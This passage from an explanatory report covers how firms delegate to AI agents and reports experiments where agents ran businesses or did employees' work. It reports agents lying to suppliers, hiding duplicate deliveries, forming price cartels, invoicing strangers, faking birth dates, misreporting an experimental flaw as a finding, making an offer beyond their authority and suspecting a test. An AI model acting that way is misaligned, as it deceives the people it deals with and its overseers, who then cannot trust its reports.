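If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the last, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm hands over the second step, although a person does it in about half the time, because giving that step to a person would mean doing or checking the time-consuming first step separately.

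The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two of four steps suit AI fairly well. If they are next to each other, the firm automates both and the total time falls from 28 minutes to about 24. If a harder step separates them, the firm should use no AI. In data on how people use AI, the steps done with AI do tend to be next to each other, even when researchers compare similar steps in different workflows, but the data don't show whether this saved money.

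A firm that automates work may hand over judgement without meaning to. If a manager asks an agent for a finished report on which lamps to stock, the agent has to decide which sales to count and which customers to leave out. The manager checks the report but never sees those choices.

The savings depend on a reliable final check. Demirer and colleagues assume that the person recognises every failure, that each step fails independently of the others, and that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. In the three-step example, about 74 per cent of attempts fail. If the person misses a quarter of these failures, about 42 per cent of the work she accepts will be wrong. Repeating the work won't help if the agent has misunderstood the request and makes the same mistake every time.

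### Changing an agent's authority over time

The calculations so far treat an agent's reliability as fixed, but it can change when a supplier updates the model or customers behave differently. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that raises or lowers an agent's authority as evidence arrives. The firm combines the agent's recommendation with one from an established method that it has already tested:

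decision = *a* × agent's recommendation + (1 − *a*) × established recommendation

The weight *a* on the agent's suggestion lies between 0 and 1. If a shop's usual formula gives an order of 40 lamps, its agent suggests 60, and *a* is 0.25, the shop orders 45.

To set *a*, the firm keeps a list of possible conditions, such as normal demand and a collapse in demand, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one. Dixon then calculates a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

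*H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

*H* is the firm's uncertainty about which condition holds, from 0 to 1. *D* is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and *C* is the expected loss. Suppose a collapse in demand would cost the shop $1,000. If the shop has thought for some time that the probability of a collapse is 10 per cent, the measure is about 47. If new evidence raises that probability to 50 per cent, the measure rises to about 755. The rule gives the agent less weight as the measure rises, although the firm also considers the expected benefit of following the agent and the cost of intervening.

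Under this rule, an agent gets no extra weight for reporting greater confidence. Its authority can grow only if something else improves, such as the quality of its evidence or its record in past tests. This is a sensible precaution because a language model can output "I am certain" even when its answer is wrong.

Dixon compared the adaptive policy with five simpler rules in simulated markets, including giving the agent a fixed weight and trusting it whenever its confidence passed a threshold. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or reliable. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the established method did better. The scoring penalised firms for relying on AI in risky conditions. The adaptive policy applies a similar penalty, so the test somewhat favoured it.

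The method suits decisions about quantities, such as how many lamps to order or how much to invest. A shop cannot apply it to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open a second branch, and may have no tested method to fall back on when starting a completely new kind of business.

The right amount of freedom for an agent may also depend on its firm's place in the supply chain. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). They tested AI agents in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy had only a weak relationship with costs overall, but more of it helped firms nearer the start of the chain and harmed those nearer the final customer. If the same is true of real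 supply chains, a level of autonomy that works for a factory's agent could lose money for a shop.

### Errors that averages hide

Most of these models use average costs, but agents and people with the same average error rate can expose a firm to very different losses. Suppose a chain of shops decides 10,000 refund claims a month and gets 4 per cent wrong. If the errors are independent, it will make about 400 a month, and rarely fewer than 360 or more than 440. But copies of one AI model can share a fault. In an extreme case, the agents might get every claim wrong in one month out of 25, on average, after a change to the returns form, and make no errors in the other months. The average is still 400 errors a month, but at $50 per error the bad month costs $500,000.

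Shared faults also make it less useful to have one agent check another. If two agents each err 4 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both will be wrong in only 0.16 per cent of cases. If they are copies that fail on the same cases, the second will catch none of the first's errors. Ide and Talamàs allow for part of this problem by giving all their AI agents the same knowledge, so a firm never uses one to help another.

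Rare large losses can also change the decision, and a firm may have no record of them. Suppose nearly every wrong refund costs $50, but one error in 10,000 exposes customers' bank details and costs $1 million. The average cost of an error is then about $150, which is enough to justify using the reviewer who catches 75 per cent of errors. But if the shop processed 100,000 refunds and made about 4,000 errors, there would be a 67 per cent chance that none of them was the expensive kind. Going by its records, the shop would conclude that the agent should work alone. A small shop might also not survive a $1 million loss, which matters more to its owner than the average cost.

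The error rate is often unknown at first. If an agent makes no mistakes in its first 50 refunds, its true error rate could still easily be 5 per cent. Athey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. Dixon's policy allows the firm to learn, but the firm must first list the possible conditions and estimate the loss in each. Under Knightian uncertainty it may not be able to do either. The firm could have employees keep deciding a random 5 per cent of refunds alongside the agent, at a cost of about 30 cents per refund when averaged over all refunds. This would help it notice if the agent got worse, though probably not in time to prevent a sudden failure.

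None of these models explains how a firm comes to face the decisions it does. Banerjee and colleagues take the task as given, and Demirer and colleagues the list of steps. Ide and Talamàs state that their model is "silent about where production opportunities come from". An employee who handles refunds may notice that the same lamp keeps coming back with a burnt switch and suggest that the shop stop selling it. Her $6 per refund also paid for such suggestions, and the shop will lose them when it switches to the agent unless someone thinks to ask the agent for such patterns.

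## What happens when agents run a whole business?

An agent that runs a whole business has to work out for itself what needs deciding, such as what to sell, whereas an agent that handles refunds is given each decision. Since 2025 several companies have given agents money, tools and an instruction to make a profit. Most of these businesses lost money, including some whose agents did a lot of busywork. But a vending operation became profitable, and one system of agents more than doubled the revenue of a business that its developer had bought.

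### A vending machine in an office

In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents behave over long periods, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff over a messaging service, while people from Andon Labs stocked the fridge. By Anthropic's account, the agent started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online. It also bought metal cubes after staff asked for them as a joke, sold them at a loss, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, recalls the bad deals and an identity crisis in which the agent claimed to be a person.

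Later in 2025 Anthropic tried again with newer models. It gave the agent better search tools, a record of what each item had cost, and a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The business then made a profit most weeks. Anthropic considered the procedure one of its most useful changes, so part of the improvement came from people who noticed what was going wrong and wrote instructions to prevent it.

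The profits also depended on who the customers were. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded a similar machine to give away all its stock, and that it went bankrupt.

### A simulated year of vending

Real customers differ from one month to the next, so Andon Labs also built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which every model faces the same rules. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, honest ones may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.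 The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, averaging about $15,500 over five runs. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 5, averaged about $11,200. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times Astra's result. This estimate isn't based on people playing the simulation. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but this projection is unreliable because one new model can raise the best score by thousands of dollars.

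The scores leave out the fee for running the model. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, had an average score of $14,428. After subtracting the fee and the $500 of starting money, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800, so most of Astra's lead disappears.

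Some agents earned part of their money by lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure available or made up a number on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries. However, GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied.

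Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents sell at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Opus 5 used explicit agreements, whereas the agents in Neshenko and Ryall's model reached cartel prices without communicating.

A model may also recognise a simulation, which weakens the test. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on the benchmark in November 2026 and spent the simulated year suspecting that it was being tested. It recalled details from the published paper about the benchmark, and it treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its low score may reveal little about how it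 would treat a real supplier. A few weeks later, the same model sold more than its rivals in a test with real customers.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, in April 2026. Its manager is an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models. *World's first AI store manager*, an episode from the broadcaster Komando.com, reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000, bargained with suppliers and hired staff.

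In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the rules it had written. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna gave repeated warnings before recommending dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Many managers would have dismissed someone with that record, some of them sooner, so the case is better evidence about Luna's memory than about how it judges lateness.

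By September the shop was making losses, though Schäfer found that its employees were content. Slashdot passed on a local reporter's account of visiting and finding no customers and nothing useful to buy. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If that is right, the losses may matter little to its owner, since news coverage of a failing shop also advertises the start-up.

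The Stockholm café opened in the same month. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, a $21,000 budget and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details alone. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. Baristas made the coffee and received their instructions through Slack.

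Mona was much worse at deciding how much to buy. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, though some of that spending was for setup.

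Opinions of the café varied widely at this stage. Three days after Landymore's article, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account of its first two weeks. Sales of $5,700 in about four weeks come to roughly $200 a day, which might be promising for a new café, though many of the early customers may have come out of curiosity. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fee for running Mona equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, leaving nothing to cover the baristas, the rent or the coffee.

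### Strangers get invoices

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, ran two shorter trials with fewer restrictions. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul had 24 hours, $350, a computer and an existing iPhone app named GutCheck. Its only instruction was to grow the business as much as possible, right away. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

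Saul started sensibly by checking the cash, the users and the code. It then had trouble reaching customers, so it paid $99.50 for a campaign that rewarded 50 testers for buying the app. It also sent unwanted emails to people who had tried earlier versions. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, from an opening offer of $4.99 a year to free. Bottleneck Labs gives the loss as $447, although the balance fell by only $99.50. The rest may be the cost of running the model, which the company counted as a loss in its next trial.

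In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could from any business they chose. The models sent 2,797 emails, but their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent about $360 on transactions and about $2,800 on computing.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 started a service that checked the quality of public software projects. It sent project owners free reports until email companies blocked it, then noticed that the payments company Stripe emails invoices directly to customers. The agent sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totalling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning log, it called this "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 also invoiced people who had ordered nothing, for a total of $81. It had also collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the programmers'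 forum Hacker News to advertise a CV-rewriting service, and one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

Hardly anyone saw what the seven businesses were selling. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times, and 11 real people visited their websites. The trial is good evidence of how these agents behaved when they could not find customers, but it shows little about whether anyone would have wanted the products.

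### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser, email, web hosting and the ability to start more agents. The agents had to think of their own products, which had to be things a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds, and they could not contact strangers. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

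None of the models made a profit. In the table below, the loss figures come from Andon Labs and the revenue figures from Faisal. Adding the two gives an estimate of what each model spent.

| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales | Revenue | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 |
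| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 | $1,410 |

Astra came first because Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. If a business spends *S* and gets back *r* dollars for each dollar spent, its profit is

(*r* − 1)*S*

When *r*, the revenue per dollar spent, is below 1, a business loses less by spending less. The 15 businesses together spent about $3,570 and took in $826, so *r* was about 0.23. An agent that closed its business in the first minute would have finished with more money than any of them. Fable got back 41 cents per dollar and Neon 9 cents. Astra got back nothing, but it lost less than Fable because it spent about a quarter as much.

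Astra had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, according to Andon Labs. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including at least one whose job could have met the deadline. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Astra reached its conclusion more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion turned out to be correct for a three-day contest. But an owner who wanted a business afterwards would have learned very little from Astra, because an agent that hardly tries to sell gets no evidence to correct a forecast that is too low. Neshenko and Ryall model the same problem.

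Fable's sales did provide such evidence. Fable took in $316 from four reports, about $79 each, that builders need to show that a design meets energy rules. It took in another $338 from two orders, $169 each, for funeral programmes printed or prepared on the same day. The report business lost $134, so it must have spent about $450. Two more reports sold at the same price would have produced a small profit if they had cost nothing extra to sell or deliver.

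All 12 sales in the test came through Google's advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. With the same clicks and prices, the typical rate would have raised Fable's revenue from $698 to about $1,640 and cut its average loss to about $14 per business. This gives some support to Andon Labs' view that the models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

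The ranking is fragile. One business, Same Day Funeral Programs, accounts for half of Fable's losses. The difference between Astra's and Fable's averages is not statistically significant in a standard test on the 15 results (*p* is about 0.24), though the gap between Astra and Neon is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.02). The losses also exclude the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish. Including it might change the order, since GPT-6 Astra cost nearly eight times as much as GPT-6 Sol in the vending simulation.

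### Buying a business instead of starting one

The most favourable results come from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that buys small digital businesses and has agents run them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one of the three has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent. Revenue at another is 3 per cent lower than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to assess.

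Steve-001 is a network of agents with different jobs. During a routine website update, its growth and engineering agents kept passing a task back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access it needed to make the change. The system eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. This agent's role resembles that of the manager in Coase's account of the firm, who has the authority to direct other people's work.

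An acquired business has advantages that the MMM-Bench businesses lacked. It already sells a product that somebody wants, and its records show who buys it and at what price. Steve-001 could therefore succeed mostly by making good decisions within a plan that a founder had already tested. It also has more time. Skyfall said in July that it planned to spend up to $1 million on a business and double that business's revenue within six months.

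However, the 127.7 per cent figure measures growth in revenue, not profit. A firm can usually raise its revenue by spending more on advertising, as Fable's funeral business did. The size of the business also matters, because growing from $1,000 to $2,277 a month would be easier than growing from $100,000 to $227,700. One business's revenue rose and another's fell slightly, so separating Steve-001's contribution from luck would require comparing them with similar businesses that changed hands in the same months.

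### What people still did

People made several of the most important choices in these businesses. Anthropic chose to open a shop in its office, and Andon Labs decided to open a café in Stockholm and signed the lease. Skyfall bought the businesses that Steve-001 runs, and a human owner still sets their direction and approves the decisions that matter most. Agents chose their own line of business only in MMM-Bench and in Bottleneck Labs' second trial, and even there people had told them to make money. Most of the experiments therefore test derived judgement, and none tests whether an agent would set a firm's goals without being told to.

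People also did work that the agents could not do or were not allowed to do. Baristas served customers, and staff at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal in San Francisco. Bottleneck Labs had to halt two of its agents. MMM-Bench allowed no human help, according to Faisal, yet Astra asked for it 21 times. Both Astra and Fable sent a person tasks that Neon completed alone.

Nearly all the figures come from companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop. Skyfall gave the press its revenue figures before it launched its product. Andon Labs gains attention from its experiments, and in September 2026 it announced that it was opening its platform to others. These interests are a reason to be especially careful with the good results, because a company that wants to sell agents has little reason to invent a loss. Bottleneck Labs has published the full logs of its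 second trial, so outsiders can at least check what those agents did.

### Why did the businesses lose money?

Some of the failures were due to limited memory. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks this explains the café's orders of gloves and napkins, because Mona has no record of an old order once it drops out of the context window. Luna seems to have forgotten its attendance rules for the same reason. An ordinary stock database would prevent much of this, and Anthropic's shop improved after people gave the agent better records. These memory failures are therefore weak evidence that agents lack judgement.

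Other agents lacked working tools. Saul could not post on Reddit or place advertisements with Apple and Meta, because websites blocked automated visitors or its logins failed. When it tried to pay for the tester campaign, the bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and a second card failed because its session had expired. Saul also let a web browser use up all the computer's memory, and the crash stopped work for three hours. Ordinary technical skill would have prevented the crash, but a person with the same broken cards would also have struggled to pay. Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested the card system properly.

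Dishonesty was a separate problem, and it did not always reduce an agent's earnings. In the vending simulation, Opus 5.5 could get a lower price by using a false quote. A real supplier might find out and refuse to deal with the firm again, and the owner would also suffer from the lost reputation. The instructions probably made this behaviour more likely. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that they will be judged only on their bank balance, and Bottleneck Labs' agents were told to make as much money as possible. These instructions are incomplete contracts of the kind Hadfield and Koh describe. The people who wrote them surely did not want the agents to invoice strangers, but they had not ruled it out.

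MMM-Bench ruled out contacting strangers, but its agents still differed in how honest they were. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. The more scrupulous agents needed more help from people as a result. Many websites assume that every customer is a person with a birth date, so an agent that will not make one up cannot continue.

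The choice of product comes closest to what Knight and Klein mean by judgement. Some of the agents chose badly. Mona's café had permits, suppliers and staff, but made fewer than ten sales on most days. Qwen's service checked software for people who had not asked for a check. Fable's two best sellers were sensible choices, because a builder who needs a permit and a family planning a funeral both have a deadline and a reason to pay. The agent found these markets without help, though it had not worked out how to reach them cheaply.

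Agents also differed in how much risk they took. Fable spent more than $800 on its funeral business alone, while Astra spent an average of $89 on each of its five businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, almost every agent paused for most of the time available, and one, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours without a break. Fable's approach suits an owner who can afford to lose $1,000 for a small chance of a lasting business, while Astra's suits one who needs the money back soon. Neither owner could have worked out from the ranking which agent suited them. Fable also ordered cautiously in the vending simulation but advertised heavily in MMM-Bench, so a firm cannot assume that a model will take similar risks in every setting.

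### Would people have made a profit?

None of these trials of real businesses had a human control group. Few start-ups run by people make a profit within three days, and many lose money for years while they look for customers. Fifteen people with $1,000 each and the same rules might also have lost money in all 15 businesses. They would have found websites easier to use, since websites are built for people, but their need for sleep would have been a large disadvantage.

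The samples are also too small to rule out a moderate chance of success. If agents had an 18 per cent chance of making a profit each time, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of 15 businesses did so. For one model with five businesses, the chance of no profits would still be about 5 per cent even if its success rate were 45 per cent. The café and the shop are single cases, and a bad location could explain their results as well as a bad manager could. MMM-Bench ran in early December, which may have helped some products and harmed others.

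Simulations can include people more easily, but their results conflict. Skyfall built a game about running an amusement park before it bought any businesses, and human players did several times better than the leading agents of late 2025. In Allen and McDonald's simulation of a battery company, the models did better than people. The two games require different skills, and newer models might do better at the amusement park.

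A cost comparison also depends on what a person's time is worth. A founder who spent 40 hours on one of the MMM-Bench businesses at $20 an hour would use $800 of labour, which is more than any of the 15 lost. Agents could therefore be useful even if most of their businesses fail. At Fable's average loss, a firm could have agents try 100 ideas for about $20,300 plus computing costs, and then have people develop the few that found customers. Whether this would be profitable depends on how many of the early sales lead to a lasting business. A 77-hour trial is too short to measure that, so a firm would have to keep some of the businesses open for a year or more.

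## How well do agents do an employee's work?

Starting a business in three days is harder than most jobs. An employee joins a firm that already has customers, and someone else has usually decided what the firm sells. An agent that cannot run a café might still work well enough to replace a buyer or a researcher. Researchers have tested this by giving agents tasks from real jobs and by having them work whole days in simulated companies.

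### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI describes trying to hand his tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. People then graded the output against Epoch's standard for its staff.

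*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65. No model met the employee standard on any task in that round.

These percentages are shares of requirements met, not of tasks finished. Suppose a research report has to meet 20 requirements, such as correct figures, a readable chart and a conclusion that follows from the data. A model that scores 65 per cent meets 13 of them, and an editor has to find and fix the other seven before publication. If a model had done 65 per cent of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest, Epoch could have handed over about seven of the 11. Instead, someone would have had to reject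 or revise the work on every task. Hong and colleagues add that the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

An agent can make a serious mistake by treating a flaw in its own experiment as a finding. In a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic might have missed the mistake, because the runs really had failed and Astra's error was in how it interpreted them.

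Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended work. For example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart too crowded to communicate its point, while a staff designer drew a simple one. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of an employee.

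The test is strict in that the models couldn't get comments and try again, whereas an employee whose first draft falls short usually can. Their scores are evidence about whether they can substitute for an employee, but the same models might be much more useful to a researcher who could send work back.

Epoch also dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work. So the finding that no model met the standard on any task applies only to the remaining tasks. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, it could keep reporting the same finding while agents take over more of its work.

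### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents can complete real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and an agent passes if its result is at least as good. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 pass rates of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 is older than the versions Epoch tested.

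Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its drafts. Fable 5 had a computing budget of $150 per project, so each project that passed cost at most about $950 in computing, which could be much less than a professional charges. But a client would also have to inspect more than six results for each good one, and some of the bad ones are hard to spot. GPT-5.5, for example, delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

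Agents do far better on some other professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes a test of tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 per cent on it, give or take about five points. But on *StartupBench*, which uses tasks from AI products that people have already adopted, the strongest model completes only about 30 per cent. It often does part of a task, then fails because it doesn't follow complicated instructions or lacks specialist knowledge.

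Scores are lower still on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis launched it on 1 November 2026, when the best model scored 12 per cent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 16.4 per cent.

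For GDPx, Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth their high price. They criticise OpenAI for choosing the fields in GDPval, an earlier test of professional work, by their share of the economy. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate, where many people do ordinary office work, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent would do such work badly. Safety filters also lower the scores, because some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity and biology.

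### A whole working day

An employee has to keep several tasks going at once and fit new ones in. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether agents can do this without supervision in 56 simulated companies. Each company has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Over a nine-hour day, the agent handles routine requests and works on a project that involves several departments. It needs colleagues to do some parts of the project, and new events occur during the day. The agent passes only if it completes every duty and does nothing the company prohibits.

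Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6 per cent). Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 55.4 per cent, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20 per cent.

The pass rule helps explain why the models differ so much. Suppose a day consists of 20 independent duties, and an agent does each one correctly with probability *p*. It then passes the day with probability

*p*²⁰

An agent that gets 98.2 per cent of duties right passes about 70 per cent of days, while one that gets 92 per cent right passes only 19 per cent. The weaker agent may still do most of the work, but whether a firm could use it depends on which mistakes it makes. A forgotten reply and a forbidden payment would both fail the day, but they would cost the firm very different amounts.

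A second test shows how much an agent's work can vary when it repeats the same day. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations and ran each day three times. The work was technically easy, such as updating a schedule or sending an email, but the agent had to deal properly with its colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2 per cent of individual runs. It passed at least one run on 84 per cent of the days and all three on 50 per cent.

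Astra succeeded in all three runs on 50 per cent of tasks and in at least one run on 84 per cent. If every task had been equally hard for it, its overall success rate of 68.2 per cent would have produced figures of about 32 and 97 per cent. Astra therefore succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. A firm could use trial runs to find out which tasks the agent does well, but one success would have been misleading on the 34 per cent of tasks where Astra passed some runs and failed others.

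### Noticing what nobody assigned

Employees are often useful because they notice problems that nobody asked them about. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that she could still get a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains on either date. It did not warn her, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

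Agrawal and colleagues use the term "opportunity judgement" for this ability on a larger scale, where a person notices something worth starting or improving. Testing it is difficult because researchers need to know what the agent should have noticed. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), software generates a simulated organisation, its events and the rules that apply to them, then works out which tasks follow. For instance, three experiments might finish just as a laboratory decides that staff may compare only experiments that used the same data, and nobody tells the agent how this affects its work.

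*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much of the difficulty lies in finding out what to do. Agents received brief instructions for 101 software assignments and had to get the remaining requirements from documents and 26 simulated colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63 per cent of the tests but completed fewer than 8 per cent of the assignments. When two models received all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but did not complete more assignments. Finding the requirements was part of the problem, but the agents also failed to finish fully specified work.

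The agents usually directed their questions to the right colleague. Claude Opus 5.5 did so with 93 per cent of its first questions, but obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held. If a colleague put off answering, the agents often never asked again. 31 per cent of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

The table compares what an agent receives at the start of each test with the best result.

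| Test | Reported by | What the agent starts with | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety | A client's brief and files | 15.8% of projects |
| GDPx | Kan and colleagues | A set task in a specialist field | 19.3% |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | A set task in banking, law or consulting | 75.5% |
| SWE-CoWork | Xuan | Brief instructions and 26 colleagues | Under 8% of assignments |
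| CoworkerBench | Barres and colleagues | A position, a folder and an inbox | 68.2% of single runs |
| ORGWorld | Wong | A handbook, requests and a shared project | 69.6% of days |

The first three scores range from 15.8 to 75.5 per cent, even though the agents' work was specified for them in each case. The score depends heavily on the subject and the pass rule, so a firm cannot predict how well an agent will do a job just from whether it comes with instructions.

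### Knowing when to leave a decision to someone else

CoworkerBench gives the clearest evidence of where agents fail most, because it mixes different kinds of difficulty in the same workday. On average, agents passed 92.8 per cent of the checks on technical work, 76.3 per cent of those that depended on their relationship to other people (such as getting approval), and 61.3 per cent of those on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly.

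In one task, the agent is a programming director at a television station where a network broadcast has displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and informed everyone who needed to know. In two of its three runs, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The sales manager had formal authority over the offer, but the agent had in effect made the decision by sending the email. In one run, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read it.

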